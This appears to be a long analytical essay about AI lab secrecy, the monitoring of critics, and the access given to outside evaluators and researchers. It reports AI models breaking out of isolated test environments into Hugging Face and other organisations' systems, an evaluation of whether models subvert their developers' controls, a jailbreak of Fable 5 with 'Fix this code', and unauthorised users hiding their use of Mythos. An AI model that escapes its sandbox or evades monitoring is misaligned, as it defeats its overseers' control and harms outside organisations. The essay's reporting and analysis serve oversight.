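In September 2026 Daniel Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. He called its approach "pre-crime", a term from science fiction for arresting people before they have done anything.

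His strongest document was an Anthropic job advertisement from the previous month for an intelligence specialist, paid $180,000 to $230,000 a year, to investigate threats around the world. It listed activism, which is mostly lawful, alongside terrorism, crime and foreign governments that target AI companies. The list doesn't establish what the specialist would do about activists. The work could range from warning colleagues that a march will block a street to keeping files on the people who organised it.

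Boguslaw also drew on a 2025 podcast in which two Anthropic security managers talked to the head of Samdesk, which sells Anthropic real-time alerts about events. One manager, Keon Ellison, said Samdesk had given them about an hour's warning that organisers had brought forward a protest in a city where an Anthropic executive was attending meetings. The security team took the executive by another route to a service entrance at the hotel. The anecdote is weak evidence that Anthropic spies on its critics, because nothing in the quoted passages indicates that the protest was about AI, and a security team would do the same for an unrelated protest.

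On the podcast, an Anthropic security manager said the goal would be to move from reacting to events towards "proactive and predictive and preventative" work. That phrase comes closest to "pre-crime", but he was describing an ambition, and he was talking to a supplier that promises its product will do exactly that.

In July, Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal, "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process," and said this let it catch escalation early. The newspaper found that Anthropic's security staff had already been tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to police. The process may well have worked as intended in those cases. It would be easier to judge if Anthropic also disclosed how many of the people it tracked never did anything.

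### The user Anthropic reported

On a Friday in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned his account and notified San Francisco police the following Tuesday, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's article that relies on The San Francisco Standard. The company told officers that the man intended to kill its employees. He told the Standard that he had been joking, and police had not arrested or charged him by early September.

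Anthropic would not give the police the man's messages, citing its internal policy. Boguslaw treats this as accusing someone while withholding the evidence. A more sympathetic explanation is that a company should not hand private conversations to the police without a court order. But Anthropic had already told the police what it thought the conversation meant, so withholding the messages only partly protected the man's privacy, and it left the officers unable to judge the threat for themselves. US law generally lets communications companies disclose messages voluntarily when they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

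Anthropic did not respond to The American Prospect's request for comment. When the Standard asked about the police report, Anthropic said, "This is our safeguards process working as intended." Anthropic did not address the job advertisement or the tracking of protests in that reply.

A second report to the police counts against the idea that Anthropic acts only to protect itself. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the company alerted law enforcement to a woman in Florida who had allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Deputies arrested her at home. Brinsa adds that an automated system flagged her messages and human reviewers read them before the company made the report. He objects that Anthropic has not published its threshold for such decisions or said who makes them.

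Anthropic publishes regular reports on requests for user data. It says these cover requests from governments and police, which are different from cases where a company decides to contact the police itself. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objected to the July 2026 policy's clause on sharing personal data, which relies on the company's good faith.

Besides protecting their own staff, companies have a legal motive to report users, since they may be liable if they stay silent and someone dies. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, expressed some sympathy for Anthropic on this ground. He also warned that as AI companies become more hated, they will feel more pressure to report people who should not be targeted. OpenAI had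 not told the police that the attacker in a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT, and Altman later apologised to the town.

### Ordinary protection?

Boguslaw's report can also be read as showing Anthropic doing what large companies normally do when people threaten to kill their executives. The company had reason for concern, because the man who came to its headquarters in April with a warning about an executive's death had got in by walking closely behind an employee who had swiped a badge, according to The Currency's *The AI backlash has tech executives fearing for their lives*, which republished the Wall Street Journal's account. Personal protection is also spreading through the technology industry as executives copy one another. In Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *The backlash against Big Tech is getting violent*, an expert on executive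 pay says that executives who see rivals with bodyguards start to consider them for themselves.

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a man previously associated with the protest group Stop AI allegedly threatened to harm employees. The company advised them to take off their badges when they left and not to wear its logo. The man had said earlier that day that he no longer belonged to the group. His case gives a security team reason to monitor him, but little reason to monitor everyone who attended the same demonstrations.

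OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that human reviewers look at chats in which users seem to be planning to hurt others, and may pass those chats to the police. Users reacted angrily, and Futurism asked how OpenAI would stop someone from impersonating another person and typing threats to get armed police to raid that person's home.

Companies were tracking people who seemed dangerous before the current AI companies existed. CNBC reported in 2019 that Facebook, now Meta, kept a list of people its security staff should look out for, and sometimes used its own products to locate those it considered a credible threat. In 2020 Amazon advertised for intelligence analysts who would track "labor organizing threats" alongside other dangers. It withdrew the advertisement after an outcry and called the description an error.

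These precedents make it more believable that Anthropic's conduct is ordinary, but ordinary conduct can still do harm. Amazon's advertisement shows how easily a company's security work can extend to lawful opponents. Boguslaw worries that if the US government designated AI companies as critical infrastructure, like water or electricity, they would gain more access to government intelligence, and peaceful opponents could be labelled extremists. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has used its tracking to punish or exclude a peaceful critic.

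### Whom the measures affect

A thief, a colleague and a critic can all run into the same restriction, but some restrictions cost innocent people far more than others.

| Measure | What it makes harder | Who else may learn or say less |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval and limits on outgoing data | Copying the weights | Almost nobody |
| Turnstiles, guards and fingerprint scanners | Walking in uninvited | Visitors without an appointment |
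| Isolated computers | Hacking from outside | Researchers whose tests need those machines |
| Compartments | One insider taking many secrets | Colleagues and safety staff outside the project |
| Monitoring and interviewing staff | Theft, leaks and coercion | Employees who want to report a danger |
| Tracking protests and individuals | Attacks on staff | Critics who fear being on a list |
| Withholding research papers | Copying by rivals | Outside scientists |

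Compartments have the least visible drawback. Suppose a team finds that a new training method makes models better at programming but also more likely to deceive their users. If safety researchers don't belong to the compartment, the people best able to recognise the problem may not hear of it, and then they can't warn a regulator. A lab can avoid this by giving some of its safety staff access to every compartment, but those few employees would then know a great deal and be valuable to a spy.

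Labs also keep information about unreleased models from outsiders. Delaney and Acharya observe that the public, policymakers and outside auditors can't see the dangers of these models, which are also the ones thieves most want to steal. They recommend requiring companies to tell the government more about their most capable internal systems and security plans, along with better protection against theft. RAND's security levels allow a lab to do both.

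Unlike restrictions on access, tracking critics leaves them with as much information about the lab as before, but the lab learns more about them. People who suspect that attending a demonstration could put them on a list may stay at home.

### Did the threats cause them?

Most of these measures began before the violence of 2026, so it can't have been their original cause. OpenAI was advertising for an insider-risk investigator in early 2024, and by mid-2025 it was using fingerprint scanners and compartmentalizing information. The protest in Ellison's anecdote took place in 2024, the year before the podcast. Espionage and hacking may have been causes, since a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal forum in early 2023. Withholding research looks more like a response to competition. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the leading labs had already stopped publishing their advances, and the Financial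 Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers by six months to keep its lead.

The controls on model weights match the threat best. Turnstiles would have been a sensible response to the man who followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby. Tracking protests is a poor response to the attacks on Altman's home, since the man accused of the fire-bombing allegedly came alone at four in the morning. Monitoring individuals whose behaviour is getting worse is a better one, provided the company chooses them for their actions and not their opinions.

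Outsiders could infer that choice from the exemptions, but they can't see most of them. Meta's rule applies even to senior vice-presidents, which suggests that Meta adopted it more from fear of leaks than from dislike of critics. Anthropic's person-of-interest process would pass the same check if it covered an angry investor who made threats but left out a harsh, peaceful opponent. The company could let an independent reviewer examine the list without publishing any names.

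There is no sign yet that the labs are becoming less guarded. OpenAI has raised its requirements for its investigators, Anthropic has increased its recruitment, and experts are asking both companies to restrict their employees further. One would expect this while the threat of theft persists, but Weber would also have predicted it of any organisation that had acquired the habit of secrecy.

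## Are invited evaluators getting more access or less?

In the autumn of 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting insider-risk investigators, both also agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. On 15 October, six days after the FBI arrested the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room, Anthropic announced that it had started to open its internal systems to six people from METR, the non-profit evaluator. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of evaluators a month later. This suggests that threats don't simply make labs shut out the people who check them.

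### Access before the autumn

AI companies let outsiders test their models. OpenAI has given evaluators early versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests for several dangers, including deception and hacking. In tests like these, evaluators use their own methods, but they usually learn much more about the model than about how the company trains and uses it.

METR got more access in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working out an answer. xAI, which makes the Grok models, did not participate. METR says that by late March one of its staff had also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems to find weaknesses.

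All of this growth in access came before the fire-bombing of Altman's home in April, and access continued to grow afterwards.

### What prompted the pledges

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and, on 30 July, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which described three cases in which a Claude model had entered the real systems of outside organisations during security tests.

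These incidents strengthened the case for letting evaluators in earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that nobody could have caught the Hugging Face incident by testing a finished model, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company before release, and the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as how it responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the July incidents did happen during the companies' own testing.

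In a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that companies that agree to slow down can check that the others have done so. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wanted the evaluators to verify safety commitments, report incidents and examine how companies train their models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.

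On 12 September, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, both companies also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

The labs' own models had caused this trouble, which had little to do with spies or arsonists. It damaged the labs' reputations and perhaps their freedom to keep building more powerful systems, and that kind of threat makes an independent endorsement more valuable. Anthropic was also about to list its shares, and investors might pay more for a company that outsiders had examined.

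The pledges therefore show that a lab under attack can still give invited evaluators access when it has a strong enough reason. They don't show that the attacks had no effect, because the labs might have offered more access if nobody had been trying to steal from them.

### The argument over publication

Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies were privately asking for a good deal of control.

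The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take proprietary information to rivals. One proposal was for lab employees to watch the evaluators work. Another would have barred evaluators at one lab from working at a second lab at the same time. Having employees watch the evaluators could harm oversight, because staff are unlikely to report something awkward to an evaluator while a colleague is listening.

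Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work, and that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It acknowledged that it kept a right to approve reports from new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

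These replies confirm part of what the unnamed sources said. They also leave the labs a lot of discretion, because each lab decides when an evaluator is no longer new and which details are secret.

The AI Evaluator Forum set out evaluators' own demands in a letter. It also publishes AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work.

### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the result on 15 October, and a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), described the terms in detail. The six METR staff have company computers, workspace, and access to internal tools and systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to tell them what they would tell a colleague working on the same risks.

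Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information from evaluators, including customer data, confidential legal advice and the internal design of its models. It points out that evaluators, like bank examiners, also work with other companies and could accidentally disclose something. It considers the models' design especially likely to leak and usually of little use in judging risk. Employees can share the design with explicit approval if it matters to a question.

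The arrangement also separates the six from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. A leak would then have to come from a few people, all bound by an enforceable contract.

As 春夏冬 explains, Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator. On the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what evaluators may see for a narrow investigation, and they need its approval to publish. Evaluators on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to remove certain categories of information, but they can tell the public whether they think the cuts were justified. METR is on the top tier, which has the same publication rights and much wider access. Anthropic's other partners are all at an earlier stage.

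These terms are much better than the ones outsiders had a few months earlier. In July, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published a trial review of Anthropic's work on chemical and biological risks. SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. But Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it.

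METR can now publish without risking a veto, but Anthropic still makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into a protected category. If Anthropic applies a category too broadly, readers will know only if METR tells them.

### Who pays, and who can end the visit

Anthropic says that an independent evaluator should own no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it for money or operations. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture fits this definition less well. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Neither exists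 yet. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has reason to stay on good terms with AI developers.

Anthropic is discussing a different arrangement with METR and other non-profits, in which the non-profits would fund some of the embedded work themselves. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but it would limit oversight to what their donors can afford.

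Even an evaluator that takes no money can be too close to a lab. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. But METR's October review of an Anthropic risk report was severe in places, so these ties have evidently not stopped it from criticising the company.

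Gyges's other main objection, that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it gives METR, is harder to answer. Bank examiners, whom Anthropic cites as the precedent, work for a government agency that the bank cannot dismiss. METR can embarrass Anthropic, but it can't fine the company or stop it from releasing a model. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could help, covering who funds such evaluators, what they may see and how they stay independent.

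### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced on 16 November that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo and Transluce published enough detail to compare their arrangements with METR's at Anthropic. Apollo's details are in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce's are in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

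| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | A small team that OpenAI must approve |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they can see | Internal tools and systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data and records; monitoring systems; researchers | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
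| Who pays | METR may fund part of the work itself (under discussion) | — | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction right | Agreed categories; Anthropic decides what falls within them | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results on internal-only models |
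| Meta-transparency | Can describe its access and judge the cuts | Can explain the limits and how cuts affect its conclusions | Will report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |
| Limits on working for rivals | Team kept apart from the rest of METR | — | OpenAI screens staff for conflicts of interest |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing well. METR chooses what to investigate in that run and can question copies of the model saved at different points in training. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the proposed ban on working at two labs at once can't apply to whole organisations, though it may still apply to individuals.

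Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is the least like an independent overseer. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make training safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more useful on its own.

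Transluce's agreement reduces the harm from redactions by requiring that its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. OpenAI's managers therefore can't keep an unwelcome finding from the people who supervise them. But the committee is part of the OpenAI organisation, so the public still has to trust it to act.

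### Do the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo says the limits on its pilot are too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. According to a 4 December EconoTimes report, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

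Because its scope is narrow, Apollo's investigation is better at uncovering a problem than at ruling one out. For example, Apollo will assess the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. A single serious attempt would disprove the claim, but finding none in the part Apollo examined would be little evidence about the rest. Researchers at an organisation called Nightingale have warned that Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result.

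Two weeks before the Reuters report, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the September pledges but warned that the visits "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit such credible evaluators, but thinks they clearly don't fulfil Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention that promise, which he takes as a sign that the company may be retreating from it. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

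OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. Depending on what each assessment needs, it gives evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and conversations with staff. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

Starting small has some merit, because a company that has never had outsiders working inside it may not know what they will need or what could go wrong. Anthropic also gives new evaluators less access. But this explains the terms for a newcomer much better than those for Apollo, which had already worked with OpenAI on several studies of deceptive behaviour. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access about a month after making its own pledge.

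### When the secret is also the evidence

The hardest disputes are over facts that matter both to a competitor and to anyone judging a model's risk. A person familiar with evaluators' past dealings with the labs told Reuters that what matters to each overlaps, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

How much of a lab's secret information an evaluator needs depends on the question. An evaluator can find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon by prompting the model, without knowing its design. But measuring how much AI is speeding up a lab's own research requires evidence that includes how quickly the lab's methods are improving and how it uses its computers, which comes close to what Aschenbrenner called "algorithmic secrets". This measurement matters a great deal for safety, because a lab whose AI is building better AI could move faster than anyone can supervise.

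METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed, so METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

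Readers therefore got a verdict and a list of what was missing, but they could check very little of the reasoning. This is still much better than a verdict alone, because they know that the conclusions rest on evidence they can't see. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

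METR wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from the assessment. That right is broader than the predefined categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. Either the categories are very broad in practice, or older and newer terms were in effect at the same time.

The terms of an earlier review were worse on paper. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but that it redacted nothing and they did not change any of their conclusions. Their review was fairly brief, though, and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. The November assessment used extensive non-public data, so METR could learn more, but Anthropic also had more information it might want to withhold. Evaluators with greater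 access may well be able to publish a smaller share of what they see.

A lab's omissions sometimes make it look safer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Learning that Anthropic was unsure whether the figure was above or below two seems unlikely to help a competitor build a better model. The public learned of the difference because METR had seen both versions.

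春夏冬 describes something similar in the October review. The private report gave examples of worrying behaviour that the public one omitted. After reading them, METR thought some ways models might sabotage safety research were riskier than the public report suggested. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage and found that, on balance, the reasons the company had given publicly justified its redactions. Checking redactions is one of the most useful things an evaluator can do with privileged access, because people who have seen only the redacted version can't judge whether the cuts were justified.

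But readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the lab. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued at a conference in October that access alone doesn't make an evaluation credible. She said evaluators also need the right expertise and consistent methods, and that repeating a test may require the model weights. Anthropic and OpenAI have good reason to withhold the weights of their leading models, so other scientists often won't be able to check a result even if the report fully describes the method.

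### Keeping secrets from rivals or from attackers?

Anthropic says it withholds some safety-relevant information because it could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. The first reason is convincing for instructions that would help someone build a weapon, but much less convincing for most of the disputed limits.

Anthropic's stated reason for the November redactions was other AI developers. The reported fear behind the October negotiations was that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. A competitor that copies an idea from a published report is acting lawfully, so it isn't an external threat, but it would be one if it persuaded an evaluator to take confidential designs. Redactions guard mainly against copying, so they are chiefly a response to competition, although a foreign government can read a published report too.

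Separating METR's embedded team from its colleagues and withholding Anthropic's model architecture are both closer to defences against theft. Neither does much to hide how dangerous a model is, provided Anthropic does share the architecture when an evaluator needs it.

OpenAI's right to approve the people Transluce sends is the measure that best fits the bugging case, because a company that has found a recorder behind a television has good reason to check who will work in the building. Transluce says that OpenAI can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The same power would let OpenAI keep out an evaluator it found too critical, and outsiders could detect this only if Transluce disclosed whom OpenAI had rejected and why.

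The risk of theft is a poor explanation for the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Transluce gives no reason for the ban. A thief might learn from such results that a model was worth stealing, but not how to steal it. A competitor, however, would like to know what OpenAI is about to release. The public also knows least about internal-only models.

Attackers could reach a lab through its evaluators. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR and used it to run publicly available models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive in either case, but calls both incidents near-misses. The labs' worry about leaks through evaluators is therefore reasonable, even though neither attack came close to a lab's secrets.

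Labs and evaluators can reduce that risk without shutting evaluators out. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, background checks on new staff, and mock questioning to prepare them for people who try to extract secrets. Only the researchers on a particular evaluation can see an unreleased model's answers, and they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI also have embedded evaluators work on company devices.

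Since OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted that last safeguard, the fear of leaks alone doesn't easily explain why OpenAI gives evaluators so much less. OpenAI may consider a leak more likely after finding a recorder in its office. Altman made his pledge 18 days before that discovery, and OpenAI signed its narrower agreements about seven weeks after it, so the timing fits. But Anthropic also wanted strict control over publication in early October, and nobody had reported a recorder in its offices. Both companies clearly faced competition, from each other and from everyone else building such models.

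Anthropic also did not tighten its terms for evaluators when the bugging case became news. It gave up its veto over METR's reports in the same fortnight, although the negotiators may have settled this before the arrest. The violence in April had even less visible effect. Anthropic already had redaction rights in 2025, and nothing in the autumn terms resembles a precaution against arson.

The assessment that OpenAI and Transluce intend for early 2027 will help show why the pilots were narrow. Spies will probably be at least as interested in OpenAI by then, so if it widens access, inexperience with embedded evaluators will look like the better explanation. If it keeps the same limits after a pilot without leaks, fear of leaks will be harder to accept as the main reason.

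## Can researchers without an invitation still examine AI systems?

METR, Apollo and Transluce negotiated their access, but most outsiders who examine AI systems have no contract with a lab. They include academics who test chatbots for bias or dangerous advice, journalists who check companies' claims, and security testers who look for ways to break in. A lab can't choose these people or edit their reports, but it controls most of what they work with.

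| What outsiders use | What they can learn | How a lab can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary customer account | How the product behaves | Suspend the account, or keep the strongest model for selected customers |
| Downloadable model weights | How the model behaves with its safeguards removed | Stop releasing new ones, though it can't recall old copies |
| Published methods and safety reports | How well the lab tested a model | Publish late, in less detail or not at all |
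| Terms of use | Which tests the lab permits | Rewrite the terms, or start to enforce them |
| A bug bounty, which pays people who report security flaws | Which systems they may attack | Narrow the rules, or close the programme |

The large AI companies' terms generally forbid customers to bypass a model's safeguards, but testing whether safeguards work requires trying to bypass them. Much of this testing therefore depends on companies tolerating it. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen while he was gathering evidence that it reproduced scenes from films. In February 2024, OpenAI told a federal court that The New York Times had paid someone to "hack" its products, because the newspaper had prompted ChatGPT until it repeated Times articles. Both disputes were about copyright rather than espionage or theft.

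A company can also pay for a finding and tell the public very little. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes flaws in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. All three companies paid the researchers, but none published a warning or gave the flaws numbers in CVE, the public catalogue that security software relies on. People running older versions may never learn they are vulnerable.

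Outsiders can examine a lab's work more freely when the lab publishes something anyone can build on. The security company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software based on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026) reported in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that many remained unfixed in November. Some of the affected software belonged to Amazon, and the researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

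### A model reserved for selected organisations

In April 2026, Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking to release to the public. It offered the model to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services and the security company CrowdStrike, so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. According to *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Anthropic announced that Mythos had found thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser. Mythos had also turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous leading model.

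The selected organisations could test these claims, as could the UK AI Security Institute, which ran Mythos against simulated company networks, but an academic without an invitation could not. At first, Anthropic's agreements also limited what its partners could share. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that Anthropic revised the agreements after critics objected that a few large companies were keeping vital information to themselves. Partners may now share findings with other companies, government agencies, the volunteers who maintain open-source software, journalists and the public.

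Everyone else had to rely on indirect evidence. One count of the CVE catalogue found 75 records that mentioned Anthropic. Only 40 of them could have come from the partners' work, and 28 of those concerned Firefox. This is far fewer than the thousands of flaws across every major system that Anthropic's announcement suggested, although the catalogue would not normally include flaws still awaiting repair. The security company Aisle reproduced some of the findings with older, cheaper models that anyone can use, though it is easier to find a flaw when you know that one exists. Outsiders could therefore correct the impression the announcement gave, but they could not rerun the Firefox test.

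An unauthorized group got past the restriction. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes how the group guessed the model's online location, using information from a breach at Mercor, a recruitment company. The group reportedly asked Mythos only for harmless things, such as simple websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice.

Danger still explains this restriction better than competition does. Limiting access to a model that is good at hacking is a direct way to stop people hacking with it. Those people would mostly attack other organisations, though, so this was not strictly an external threat to Anthropic. Anthropic also relaxed the restriction quickly, putting a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with added safeguards on 9 June. In September, OpenAI similarly limited the strongest hacking abilities of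 its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The choice of partners is more open to criticism. Microsoft and Amazon maintain software that billions of people depend on, but they have also invested in Anthropic, and an academic security laboratory could have tested Mythos with less reason to judge it favourably.

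Governments can also cut off access to a model. Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to it and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. The government was reacting to research on bypassing Fable's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who says she was the only outside expert to read the research paper, reported that the technique amounted to typing "Fix this code" (*Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*).

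Fortune (2026) reported that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the controls. They argued that taking the best tools from defenders without good reason was dangerous while adversaries were advancing. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) adds that the administration dismissed the expert Anthropic had consulted as a "radical Democrat", although she had helped the Defense Department set up its own bug bounty. Anyone who finds a way around a model's safeguards now has to consider that reporting it could lead to everyone losing access to the model.

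### Did Cathedral break the rules?

In October 2026, the startup Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic uses for administration and sales. Cathedral says they reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and messages in which staff discussed advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

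Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the researchers had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to its suppliers' software. "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us," a spokesperson said (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

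The fullest account of the dispute over the rules is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese article based on The Washington Post's reporting. Cathedral says it worked under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, accessed as little data as possible, reported its findings through the programme, and told the suppliers. Anthropic says Cathedral did not fully follow the programme's rules, did not truthfully disclose everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerated what the findings meant for national security.

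Bug-bounty programmes usually exclude suppliers' software, because a company can't give permission to attack something it doesn't own. They also usually require testers to stop once they have proved they can get in. If Anthropic's rules were similar, Cathedral probably broke them, and accessing salaries, transcripts and staff messages sounds like more than it needed to do to prove it could get in. The accusation that Cathedral hid some of its activity is more serious, but outsiders can't assess it without both sides' records.

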